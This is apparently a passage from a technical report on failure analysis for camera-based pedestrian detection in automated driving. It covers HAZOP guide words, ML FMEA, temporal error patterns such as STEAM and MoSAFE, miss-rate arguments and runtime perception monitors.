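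A simplified HAZOP for software has existed since the 1990s, but it assumes simple data, such as single numbers. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the eleven original guide words. They dropped "before" and "after", because the car's decisions depend on which objects are in the model and not on the order in which the software found them. They added "intermittent" for an object that the software finds, loses and finds again. This could count as a special case of "no", but a separate word makes engineers consider it. That leaves ten:

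| Guide word | Meaning for perception |
|---|---|
| No | The software misses a relevant object |
| More | It reports several objects that are not there |
| Less | It misses several objects |
| As well as | It reports an object that is not there |
| Part of | It misses an object that is there |
| Other than | It gives an object the wrong class |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign, so a pedestrian who is approaching seems to be moving away |
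| Early | It identifies an object earlier than necessary, which may trigger a needless response |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
| Intermittent | An object comes and goes, or its class changes, from image to image |

Several of these guide words overlap. "No" and "part of" are almost the same, and Molloy and McDermid think that five of the words might, with experience, be reduced to false positives and false negatives. "More" and "less" could still be useful for errors in counting objects of the same class.

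A guide word helps engineers identify a deviation, but they still have to decide whether it is dangerous. In one of Molloy and McDermid's examples, a Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a truck crossing the road. They consider this unlikely to be hazardous, because the false truck disappears as the car drives on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could make a car slow down and surprise the drivers behind it. In a third example, a detector missed three partly hidden pedestrians at a crossing but detected the pedestrian most at risk, so the car's behaviour was arguably still safe.

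They therefore analyse one driving scenario at a time and record each deviation with its hazard, consequences, causes and any resulting safety requirements. The tables grow quickly, with 26 deviations in their example of camera-based lane centring, each considered for motorways, A-roads and urban roads.

The rows also need careful checking. One of their tables for radar-based emergency braking lists early braking as the effect of the radar overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead. Another correctly lists the same error as a cause of late braking, which is also what the wrong camera height causes in the saloon.

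Molloy and McDermid argue that designers' competence is not enough to catch these problems, since such malfunctions still end up in cars on the road. To keep the analysis manageable for a real car, they suggest that carmakers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions such as lane centring and extend them when a design is new, as engineers do in civil aviation. This seems reasonable, but the method had had little practical testing when they published it. They were trying it on a small delivery robot in a university building.

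### Different failure modes for classes and distances

The seven function failure modes in the FMEA handbook serve much the same purpose as guide words. Campean and colleagues adapted them for AI components and added "early function". They treated categorical outputs, which come from a fixed list, separately from continuous outputs such as a distance. They ruled out "exceeding function" for categorical outputs, but it still applies to a distance because a distance can be slightly or grossly wrong.

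Campean and colleagues tried their version on a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of existing cars with this feature complain of missed signs and of harsh braking after the car detects a limit that is too low. The sign reader has two main outputs, the speed limit (categorical) and the distance to the sign (continuous). They analysed the two separately and then combined the results, since the car can read the wrong limit and still get the distance right.

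The study reports that the categories worked well, but the test was a paper exercise on a feature without a finished design, and the study calls it a preliminary validation. It didn't compare the new list with the original to see whether engineers would find more failures with the new one.

As they point out, analysing the outputs separately is correct only if the outputs fail independently. This is not always true of the pedestrian detector. Suppose a low wall hides the lowest 40 centimetres of a woman's legs. The detector is more likely to miss her because it sees less of her. If it does find her, the box ends at the top of the wall instead of at her feet. With the camera 1.3 metres above the road, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a true distance of 20 metres, the bottom of the box is 45 pixels below the horizon instead of 65. The software then calculates a distance of

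1,000 · 1.3 / 45 = 28.9 metres

At 50 km/h, she appears to be 2.1 seconds away instead of 1.4. The same wall increases both errors, so the team should consider them together.

For categorical outputs, engineers can also divide "wrong class" more finely. Schmitt and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Salay, Angus and Czarnecki that applied FMEA to a classification model in an automated driving case study. For the pedestrian detector, a team could list every possible confusion as a separate failure mode. Three classes (pedestrian, cyclist and car) plus "nothing there" give 12 confusions. Missing a pedestrian is the most dangerous for the person on the road, while mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may make no difference if the car brakes for both.

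### Eight failure modes of the pedestrian detector

The table below applies the guide words to the detector and its tracker, for a car that has a timer to detect missing images but no second sensor that could confirm a pedestrian.

| Failure mode | Guide word | Triggering condition | Effect on braking | Would anything on board notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | No | An open umbrella hides her head and shoulders | The car does not brake | No. An empty list is also correct for an empty road |
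| Phantom pedestrian | As well as | A bus shelter carries a life-size photograph of a person | The car brakes hard for nothing | No. The brakes do what the braking logic requests |
| Two people in one box | Less | One person walks close behind another | The car brakes late if the hidden person steps out | No |
| Wrong class | Other than | A man pushes a bicycle across the road, and the detector reports a cyclist | The car may predict a faster path and brake at the wrong moment | Only if the class keeps changing and a check looks for this |
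| Wrong distance | More | A low wall hides her feet | The car brakes late | Not from a single image |
| Flickering detection | Intermittent | The shadows of trees fall across her | The tracker accepts her late, and the car brakes late | Possibly. The tracker can register the gaps but needs a rule for them |
| Identity swap | Other than | Two people pass each other in front of the car | The car predicts that the person stepping into the road is leaving it | No. Both boxes are correct |
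| Stale output | Late | A crowded scene slows the computer down | The car acts on an old position and brakes late | Yes, if the software checks the age of each result |

If the detector reports a pedestrian who is not there, the deceleration check that guards against a stuck brake circuit does not catch the error, because the car brakes exactly as the mistaken request specifies.

In an identity swap, the detector finds two people and gives each the right class and position, but the tracker attaches each person's past movement to the other. Engineers will find this failure only if they include identity among the quantities they combine with the guide words. A related problem occurred before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. As Molloy and McDermid explain, the software discarded the pedestrian's past path whenever it reclassified her, and at one point it predicted that she would move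 along the turning lanes instead of across the road.

Stale outputs are just as easy to miss. If the computer takes half a second too long to process each image, a car at 50 km/h has travelled another 6.9 metres by the time the result arrives. The lists may still arrive ten times a second, so a timer that only checks for missing lists would not detect the delay. The radar tables in Molloy and McDermid's paper also omit stale measurements. They apply "late" to the braking but not to the distance measurement, and every cause they list for late braking is an incorrect value rather than an old one.

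Stale output is the only failure in the table that a simple check can reliably catch. If every list includes the time the camera took the image, the braking logic can reject old results without any information about the road. To catch the other seven, the car would need independent evidence of who is on the road, or at least a comparison across several images.

A fix for one failure mode can make another worse. For example, lowering the confidence threshold reduces missed detections but increases false ones. Burton notes that a model may have to meet several safety goals with conflicting acceptance criteria, and suggests treating safety assurance as an optimisation problem. An FMEA team therefore has to rate all the rows again after each change.

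### A short list with open-ended causes

Researchers who classify perception failures differ mainly in how finely they divide wrong outputs. Molloy and McDermid use ten guide words, Campean and colleagues use eight function failure modes, and Salay and colleagues recognise only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input.

The list of failure modes is fairly stable. When electric unicycles appear on the roads, they are a new triggering condition, but the resulting failure is still a missed pedestrian, a wrong class or another mode on the list. The team needs to add failure modes only when the detector gets new outputs, such as an estimate of where a pedestrian is looking.

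The causes are much harder to list. All 26 deviations in the lane-centring example have "incorrect interpretation of camera data" among their causes. That description fits almost any perception error, but it gives developers nothing to fix. A useful description would specify the kind of scene or the gap in the training data that caused the error.

There are too many scenes to list. Twenty kinds of clothing, ten kinds of lighting, ten postures and five degrees of concealment give 10,000 combinations for the missed pedestrian alone, without counting the weather, the background or anything the person might be carrying. A team can choose the combinations that seem most dangerous, but the network may have difficulty with one that a person would consider harmless.

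Burton suggests also working in the opposite direction, from specific failures found during validation back to their causes. This avoids the endless list, since the team starts with an image that the network got wrong. However, the team can only analyse failures already found in testing.

### Torc's FMEA for the training process

A process FMEA is easier to fill in because developers know the steps they follow. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt and colleagues describe such an analysis for machine learning. Most of them work for Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, and one works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They treat the trained model as the product of a manufacturing process. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), they explained that a good process should produce a good model.

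They divide the process into eleven steps and list possible failures and mitigations for each. The following table gives one example per step.

| Step | Possible failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team requests too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Include varied scenes and rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | The imported data are incomplete or inaccurate | Automate the import |
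| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data get through | Check the data against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces a bias | Standardise data cleaning |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely or not closely enough | Test it repeatedly on data left out of training |
| 7. Tune model | The team chooses poor training settings | Search the settings systematically |
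| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Nobody notices that performance is getting worse | Log predictions and set alerts |
| 10. Validate model | The test data do not represent real use | Test under real conditions |
| 11. Analyse model feedback | The world changes and the model becomes outdated | Monitor for such changes |

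Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning experts already know these mitigations. They argue that developers usually apply them when a model performs badly, whereas an FMEA makes the team consider them in advance. They have published a template with many rows filled in, which developers can download, adapt and use as a checklist. If a released model fails, the team can check the template for a step that needed more attention.

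Some of the paper's pairings of failure modes with mitigations are weak. For example, it proposes optimising the training settings automatically to mitigate choosing the wrong algorithm, but this only finds the best settings for that algorithm. At the event, the authors suggested better remedies, such as documenting the characteristics of the data and comparing two or three models.

The text and the template also use the usual FMEA categories inconsistently. The text lists "poor handling of missing values" as a failure, while the template lists it as a cause of the failure "insufficient data processing". A team may find it hard to compare ratings if one worksheet treats a problem as a failure and another treats it as a cause. The template still uses the risk priority number, which the 2019 FMEA handbook replaced.

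The authors explained at the event that the severity ratings carry over from the FMEA of the whole system and do not come from the training process. A labelling mistake that makes the pedestrian detector miss people would therefore have the same severity as a missed pedestrian, however trivial the mistake looks to the labelling team.

### The 2026 version and the evidence of use

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds two stages to the process. "Step Zero" covers defining the problem and conducting a hazard analysis of the whole system. A new fifth step covers constructing ground truth (the labels that the model learns to reproduce) or, for models that learn by trial and error, reward signals.

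Both additions fill obvious gaps. The authors said at the 2025 event that using the ML FMEA without a hazard analysis would be problematic, and "Step Zero" now makes that analysis part of the method. The original process had no separate step for labelling, although labels largely determine what a pedestrian detector learns.

The 2026 paper also introduces scales suited to machine learning for rating severity, occurrence and detection, because the usual scales had proved ambiguous. It maps the method's documents to the requirements of several standards, including ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

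There is still little evidence that the method works. The 2025 paper left a proof of concept to future work, and by June of that year Torc had been working on one for several months. The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the method "proven" and mentions applications to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot, but it doesn't give the number of problems the teams found or show that the resulting models made fewer dangerous errors. All of these accounts come from people who helped develop the method. A more convincing test would have independent teams build the same detector with and without the ML FMEA and compare its errors on new scenes.

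### A careful process can still produce a flawed network

A process FMEA is good at finding careless steps. Suppose a team has 500,000 training images, and in one of every 5,000 the labellers have missed a person in a wheelchair. If the team rechecks 1% of the images, the 5,000 it checks will include one such error on average, with about a 37% chance of including none. Even if the sample includes one, a checker who follows the same labelling instructions may accept the missing label. After analysing this failure in the FMEA, the team could decide to correct the instructions and check a larger sample of images with wheelchairs.

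A process FMEA of training can't predict which scenes the finished network will get wrong. Training usually starts from random weights, so if a team trains the same network twice on the same data, the two versions may detect the same number of pedestrians but miss different ones, even though the process FMEA would be identical for both.

An audience member at the event asked how the method covers unknown unknowns, especially in perception. The authors replied that it was only one tool among many, but that applying it with experts can still reveal problems nobody had considered. This is plausible for mistakes in the training process, but experts are much less likely to guess that a network will miss people wearing coats with a certain pattern.

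Another participant said that a discussion of the problems ISO 21448 covers was missing. The authors replied that AI safety is developing into a field separate from that standard. They expect a careful training process to leave fewer unknown problems for the later analysis of the whole vehicle. They may well be right, but they gave no measurements to support this expectation.

A team can't use the method to determine how good a model has to be. When asked at Torc's event how to judge whether the mitigations are strict enough, the authors said that the required strictness has to come from the safety goals for the whole system. As an illustration with invented numbers, they suggested deriving performance criteria from the 10 FIT target for ASIL D. But that target is for random hardware failures, and a test large enough to show such a low error rate for a network is hardly practical.

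The process FMEA is probably most useful once tests have found a particular failure. When a model fails in a certain kind of scene, developers tend to conclude that it needs more training data, but the data may be fine and the labels systematically wrong. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses people behind umbrellas. The team may have collected too few images of them, or the labellers may have skipped everyone whose face they couldn't see. More images would help in the first case, but in the second the labellers would skip the people in the new images too.

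## When errors over several frames become hazardous

A team that knows why its detector misses people behind umbrellas still has to work out how many misses the car can tolerate. The camera delivers ten images, or frames, a second, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it can still detect them in the next, a tenth of a second later.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h should start braking 1.5 seconds before it would hit a pedestrian, when she is 20.8 metres away. The car travels 2.8 metres while the brakes build up pressure and another 12.1 metres while braking at 8 m/s², which leaves about 6 metres to spare. If the tracker has not confirmed a track for her by then, each frame of delay uses up 1.4 metres of that margin.

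| Delay, in frames | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The car stops 4.6 metres before her |
| 4 | The car stops 0.4 metres before her |
| 5 | The car hits her at about 14 km/h |
| 10 | The car hits her at about 40 km/h |

The order of the misses matters too. If the tracker accepts an object only after three detections in a row, it never accepts a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every third frame, even though the detector finds her in two thirds of the frames.

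A per-frame error rate is the wrong unit for a fault table because it doesn't show how errors are grouped across frames. As with Burton's requirement for stop signs, a 5% miss rate can mean that the component misses every pedestrian in one frame out of 20, which is probably harmless, or that it misses one pedestrian in 20 completely. The table should give the probability of a dangerous run of misses per encounter.

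In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to test how missed detections affect collisions. They replaced the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a model that hid the vehicle ahead for intervals of varying length. A higher detection rate prevented more collisions, but only up to a rate of about 75%, and the length of the gaps in detection had a much greater effect.

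In a second scenario, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The model detected her in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new object. When this happened in nearly half the frames, the software could not estimate her speed and did not brake. Frequent brief errors were fairly harmless when the car was following a vehicle but dangerous here. Piazzoni and colleagues invented the error patterns, so their results show how driving software responds to such errors, not how often real detectors make them.

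### STEAM: patterns of error and patterns of behaviour

ISO 21448 explains how a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour, but it has no concept for a sequence of errors. In 2024, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo and Hiroshi Kuwajima of the car supplier DENSO added one in their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM). SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. STEAM uses four terms:

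- An error sequence is a component's errors over successive time steps. It is hazardous if it results from a functional insufficiency and causes hazardous behaviour.
- A hazardous error pattern describes a whole class of such sequences for one component, for instance "the detector misses the obstacle for at least two seconds in total during the approach".
- A hazardous behaviour is a dangerous deviation by the whole vehicle from what it should do, such as not braking.
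- A hazardous behaviour pattern specifies how large this deviation must be, and how long it must last, to be dangerous in a given scene.

One hazardous sequence can lead to another. For example, missed detections can lead to a wrong prediction, which leads to a wrong plan and then to a lack of brake force.

STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scene by whether they affect the car's sensors and whether they affect the harm:

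| | Affects what the sensors deliver | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects whether the behaviour causes harm | An obstacle in the lane | A slippery road, for a camera |
| Does not affect it | The obstacle's colour | Conditions the analysis can ignore |

This lets engineers divide the work. They need to know the obstacle and the road surface to work out how long a braking interruption can safely last. They need to know the colour only to estimate how often the detector will cause such an interruption.

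### MoSAFE: working back from the crash to the detector

Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive the patterns in four steps, using their accompanying method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE). Their main example is a car approaching a stopped vehicle.

**Model the scenario.** The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the stopped vehicle is 117.5 metres ahead. Normally the car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and comes to rest after 15 seconds, 5 metres behind the vehicle. It can brake at up to 8 m/s². The software continually recalculates the braking it needs from the speed *v* and the remaining distance *d*:

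a = v² / (2 · (d − 5))

The hazardous behaviour is that the car stops braking when it should brake. The model uses the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption unless it is already at top speed. In one run, braking stopped for 1.9 seconds, after which the car needed to brake at 2 m/s². Braking later stopped for another 2.1 seconds, and then even full braking could not prevent a collision at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result.

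Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a theorem that one continuous interruption can always replace several and do more damage. They therefore only have to calculate the shortest single interruption for each impact speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this gives:

| Worst possible severity | Impact speed | Total interruption | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | – | under 1.97 s | – |
| S0 | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s | 19 |
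| S1 | up to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s | 23 |
| S2 | up to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s | 28 |
| S3 | up to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s | 36 |

The 1.97 seconds play much the same role as the fault tolerant time interval for a hardware fault. The severity classes apply to belted people in the front seats of the moving car. A pedestrian hit at 5 m/s has no such protection, so a team would need a different severity table for pedestrians.

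The engineers then reason backwards to find the weakest precondition, which is the condition on a component's input that covers every error sequence leading to the hazardous behaviour and no others. This is easy for the braking logic, because it stops braking whenever the tracker reports nothing ahead. The dangerous pattern is therefore the same at the tracker's output as at the brakes, with errors in at least 19 of 150 steps.

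The tracker is harder to analyse because it keeps tracking an object through several consecutive misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima replace the exact condition with the simpler, broader condition that at least 19 detections are missed anywhere in the 150 frames. This condition includes many harmless sequences. For example, a detector that missed every second frame would miss 75 detections, but the tracker could bridge every gap. In their model, every dangerous sequence has at least 19 misses, so limiting the probability of 19 or more misses also limits the probability of a crash.

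This relies on the tracker never adding errors of its own, which isn't true of every tracker. *Albireo* (2026), a study of video object detection on small computers, points out that an object can disappear for several frames around a brief miss if the tracker needs several detections before it reports anything. With a tracker that requires three detections in a row, 18 misses, one every third frame, could hide a new object for 54 frames, or 5.4 seconds. Under the limit of 19, this sequence would count as safe.

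Each node in a MoSAFE fault tree is a pattern over time, whereas the nodes in an ordinary fault tree are single events, such as "the sensor fails". Hazardous braking, for example, can result from too many missing tracks, from underestimating the car's own speed too much, or from both. If the two causes are independent and rare, the probability of hazardous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

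The tree also shows which errors matter less. If the brakes deliver 14% less than the software requests throughout the approach, the car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the software repeatedly detects that the car is too fast and brakes harder. Even a 50% reduction uses up less than 2 of the 5 metres. The software can't correct for a missed obstacle in this way, because it hasn't detected anything to brake for.

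### Checking the model in simulation

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then tested the method on a real driving system in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to that system's speeds, brakes and delays, and calculated that the car could tolerate 7 missed frames. Once the tracker had found the obstacle, it could bridge another 9, so up to 16 missed frames should be safe.

Between 23 and 27 consecutive misses were injected at the moment the model identified as the worst, with 100 runs for each number. No runs ended in a collision with 23 misses, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the interruption.

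The detector requirement therefore limits the probability of missing the obstacle in 24 or more of 56 consecutive frames, the number that normally pass while the car stops. This is much more useful in a fault table than "the detector misses an obstacle". However, the figure of 24 comes from the simulation, and the guarantee from the model covers only 16 misses. A hundred runs without a collision are also compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

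All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on a desktop computer. Testing random error sequences without a model would probably have taken far longer, since most such sequences are harmless.

### From a crash rate to a miss rate

The idea of hazardous patterns comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety arguments for automated cars set limits on crashes, while tests of perception components report per-frame accuracy, and that nothing connects the two. Their argument makes the connection in five steps:

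1. Set a limit on the probability that the component's errors cause a crash.
2. Divide this limit among the hazardous scenarios, each with its own pattern of errors, and reserve a share for scenarios that nobody has listed.
3. Break down the probability for each scenario into three factors.
4. Divide the second factor by conditions that make perception harder, such as crowds or rain.
5. Translate the pattern into a miss rate for single frames and measure it on matching test data.

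The three factors in the third step are

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario, pattern) · P(pattern | scenario) · P(scenario)

Only the middle factor depends on the detector, so when the developers retrain the network, they can keep most of the argument and repeat the measurements.

In this example, a car again approaches a stopped car, but it uses a lidar detector, which measures distances with laser pulses. The approaching car travels at 40 km/h and can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². In the worst case, losing track of the stopped car for 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames at ten frames a second, is enough for a collision if the loss starts 19.65 metres away. The tracker loses a car only after 9 consecutive misses, so a collision requires the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames of the approach.

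If the misses are independent and each frame has miss rate *p*, the probability of this pattern is

Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to place k misses in 55 frames. Salay and colleagues measured *p* on frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Germany, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval:

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Probability of 14 or more misses |
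|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

The detector performed slightly better in crowded scenes, but only 67 test frames showed such scenes. The resulting uncertainty is so large that crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, although they make up only about 4% of driving. More test data might lower their calculated risk considerably without any change to the detector.

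With one stopped car every 500 metres, the final limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for each tenth of a second. An hour contains 36,000 such intervals, so the limit allows about one crash in 126 hours of driving. The example was meant to demonstrate the method, and the true crash rate could be much lower because the calculation counts every occurrence of the pattern as a crash.

The argument assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, that the list of patterns includes every dangerous sequence, and that the test frames resemble those the car will encounter. The formula also assumes that the detector's misses are independent of each other. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

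That last assumption can lower the estimated risk by more than all the cautious assumptions raise it. If the detector never recognised 1% of stopped cars, the probability of the dangerous pattern would be at least 1%, about 100 times the 0.01% calculated in the example for all scenes together.

### Ten misses in a row

An invented example with the pedestrian detector shows how much depends on independence. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians per frame, and ten consecutive misses lead to a collision. If the frames are independent, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in ten given frames is

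0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

If each miss makes the next one 90% likely, it is

0.05 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.019

or about 2%, roughly 200 billion times as high. Both detectors are right in 95% of the frames. In 1,000 frames, the first leaves about 48 gaps, nearly all of them a single frame long. The second leaves about five, which last ten frames on average.

An engineer can therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of a collision from a claim of 95% accuracy, and the figure is also a poor guide to improving the detector. Halving the second detector's miss rate to 2.5% halves the probability of ten misses in a row to about 1%. Lowering the chance that a miss continues from 90% to 80% instead reduces that probability to 0.7%, without changing average accuracy, and lowering it to 50% reduces the probability to 0.01%.

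Requirements for short sequences are an improvement, but they can also average out the worst cases. SMIRK's limit applies to only 99% of five-image sequences, so a network that detected 99 of 100 pedestrians perfectly and never detected the other could still meet it.

Misses are likely to come in long runs because whatever caused one is usually still there in the next frame. The light, the background and a person's clothing hardly change in a tenth of a second. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models this persistence with a hidden property, "detectable", which can change from one time step to the next. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for virtual tests, makes the probabilities of losing and regaining an object depend on how much of it is visible.

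Both use Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The 90% example does too, and it may still be too optimistic. It gives a run of errors a 10% chance of ending at each frame, however long the run has lasted, but a network that cannot recognise a certain coat may miss the person wearing it until the car reaches them.

### What recent studies measure

Researchers have started to measure gaps as well as averages. *GateTrace* (2026) counted people crossing a line in crowd videos after deleting half of the observations. The system found about 90% of the crossings when the deletions were scattered, but only 22% when they were consecutive. This isn't a driving task and the gaps were artificial, but the comparison isolates the effect of timing because the number of missing observations was the same.

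*Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) examines cases where a detector finds a pedestrian continuously for half a second and then loses them. It measures how often a tracker keeps following the same person across gaps of each length. *Following the Flow* (2026) studies small objects seen by event cameras, which record changes in brightness, and reports the longest run of missed detections for each object. A developer could use the same measure for pedestrians.

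Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and a falsely detected object by how much speed the car would lose. They combine the ratings over each object's whole track. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for being critical. They recommend using the ratings to find failures worth examining, but warn that the ratings can't replace tests in which the car reacts to the errors.

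None of these measures gives a general figure to replace the invented 90%. The length of the runs depends on the network, the camera and the scene, so developers have to measure it for their own detector.

Keeping objects in the tracker for longer would bridge more gaps in detection, but it would also retain false and outdated objects. *Albireo* retains an object for at most two missed frames, because windows of five or eight frames left old boxes in place and reduced accuracy. In a car, such long windows could prolong ghost braking.

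### Too few independent encounters

Long runs of errors are rare, so a team needs many separate encounters to measure them. A dataset with many frames may contain too few separate recordings for this. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether lidar detectors kept their share of false detections below a limit when conditions changed, such as from clear weather to rain. Treating every frame as independent gave a definite result in 168 of 240 tests, but treating each recording as one unit gave a definite result in only 5.

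Error rates should be estimated per scene rather than per frame, because frames from the same recording aren't independent. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Showing with 95% confidence that errors occur in fewer than 1% of scenes would take about 300 independent scenes without an error.

Patel and Jung studied false detections, but the same applies to missed ones. Showing that a dangerous run occurs in fewer than one approach in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent approaches with no such run. The KITTI frames in the stopped-car example probably come from a much smaller number of recordings, which would make the example's confidence intervals too narrow.

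The patterns are also specific to one car and one scenario. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the limit of 9 plus 5 missed frames for a camera-based detector. That limit depends on the original car's brakes, speed and tracker, and a car with stronger brakes could tolerate more misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have modelled six scenarios so far. Each new scenario needs its own analysis, and they expect complicated ones to need simulation instead of exact calculation.

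They also argue that engineers don't always have to identify triggering conditions, although ISO 21448 requires it. It may be impossible to say what made a network miss a particular object, but a team can divide driving into categories and measure how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each. This is enough to estimate the risk if the categories cover real driving well, but it doesn't tell the developers what to fix.

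MoSAFE also requires components to exchange information that people can understand, such as a list of objects. It does not work for a system made up mainly of neural networks that pass internal values to each other, because engineers can't specify what a missed pedestrian would look like in those values.

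## What a monitor can detect in one perception component

Developers can count a detector's misses in a test because people have labelled the pedestrians in the test images. There are no such labels on the road, so the car needs a monitor, a runtime function that estimates whether the detector's current output is reliable. If a monitor caught nearly all dangerous misses in time, engineers could treat those misses much like hardware faults that a safety mechanism controls.

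ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both suggest monitoring software while it runs. But *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale et al., 2020) points out that conventional monitors apply fixed rules to events such as brief hardware errors, software crashes and a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD). Predicting that a network will miss a person is a different task, and no simple rule distinguishes a correct empty list of detections from a wrong one.

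### What monitors observe

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and sorts many monitors by whether they examine the network's input, its internal values, its output or a second sensor. A second sensor lies outside the component, so the table below covers monitors that work with the camera and its detector alone.

| What the monitor observes | What it computes | What triggers the alarm |
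|---|---|---|
| The camera | Whether images arrive on time, and how bright and sharp each part of them is | Images stop, or part of the picture stays dark, blurred or unchanged while the car moves |
| The input's distance from the training data | How far the image, or the network's internal values for it, lie from those seen in training | The distance exceeds a threshold |
| The network's uncertainty | A confidence score, or the spread between several slightly different answers | The score is too low or the spread too wide |
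| The output | The size, position and movement of each box | A box breaks a rule or a learned pattern |

Camera checks are the monitors most like ordinary hardware diagnostics. According to Ferreira and colleagues, conventional image processing is good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and researchers have used it to find water drops in driving images. It works less well when the content of the image changes, such as when a new kind of object appears. It also can't detect that the perception component has missed an object in a sharp, well-lit image.

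A monitor can measure an image's distance from the training data in several ways. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar one. Another method records the range of each internal value during training and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range, such as 4.5 when the range was 0.2 to 3.1. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a separate autoencoder may learn different features from the detector and could therefore accept an image that the detector can't handle. None of these methods is designed to catch errors on familiar images.

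Output checks can use simple geometry. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels tall at a distance of 20 metres. If the bottom of a 300-pixel-tall pedestrian box meets the road at that distance, the pedestrian would have to be 6 metres tall, so the monitor can reject the box. Other checks compare successive images. One described in the survey flags objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and another learns which box sizes are normal in each part of the picture.

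Checks like these could catch a flickering detection or a class that keeps changing, but not a pedestrian the detector never finds, because an empty list of detections in every image is consistent. A life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter would also pass, since it is the right size and stays still like someone waiting for a bus.

### Uncertainty and calibration

Neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a confidence score is not a reliable monitor by itself. Developers therefore check a network's calibration, which is how well its scores match the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated detector, 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct.

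Suppose boxes with a score of 0.98 turn out to be correct only 88% of the time. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A raw score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 with T = 1 and 0.88 with T = 2, so choosing T = 2 corrects this overconfidence. But the order of the boxes by confidence stays the same, so a monitor that rejects the least confident tenth will reject the same boxes as before and won't find more errors.

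Calibration is also an average. A perfectly calibrated detector that processes ten images a second and outputs one box with a score of 0.99 in each will produce an average of 360 wrong boxes an hour. A missed pedestrian may have no score at all. If the software discarded a box with a score of 0.3, a monitor could still examine it, but the network may never have proposed a box.

Other methods compare several answers for the same input and raise an alarm when they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout gets these answers by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, while an ensemble uses several separately trained networks. Mohseni and colleagues cite a steering network that needed 128 runs to estimate its uncertainty, which would mean 1,280 runs a second for the camera in the pedestrian detector. Ferreira and colleagues say that methods with provably accurate estimates are too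 slow for real-time use, and that the approximations either still require too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. Even a fast method would miss any error on which all the answers agree.

### A familiar image and a confident error

Suppose a detector repeatedly misses a pedestrian crossing an ordinary street in daylight. None of the four kinds of monitor raises an alarm, because the camera works, the images resemble thousands in the training set, no box has a low score, and the detector's list of objects is consistently empty from one image to the next.

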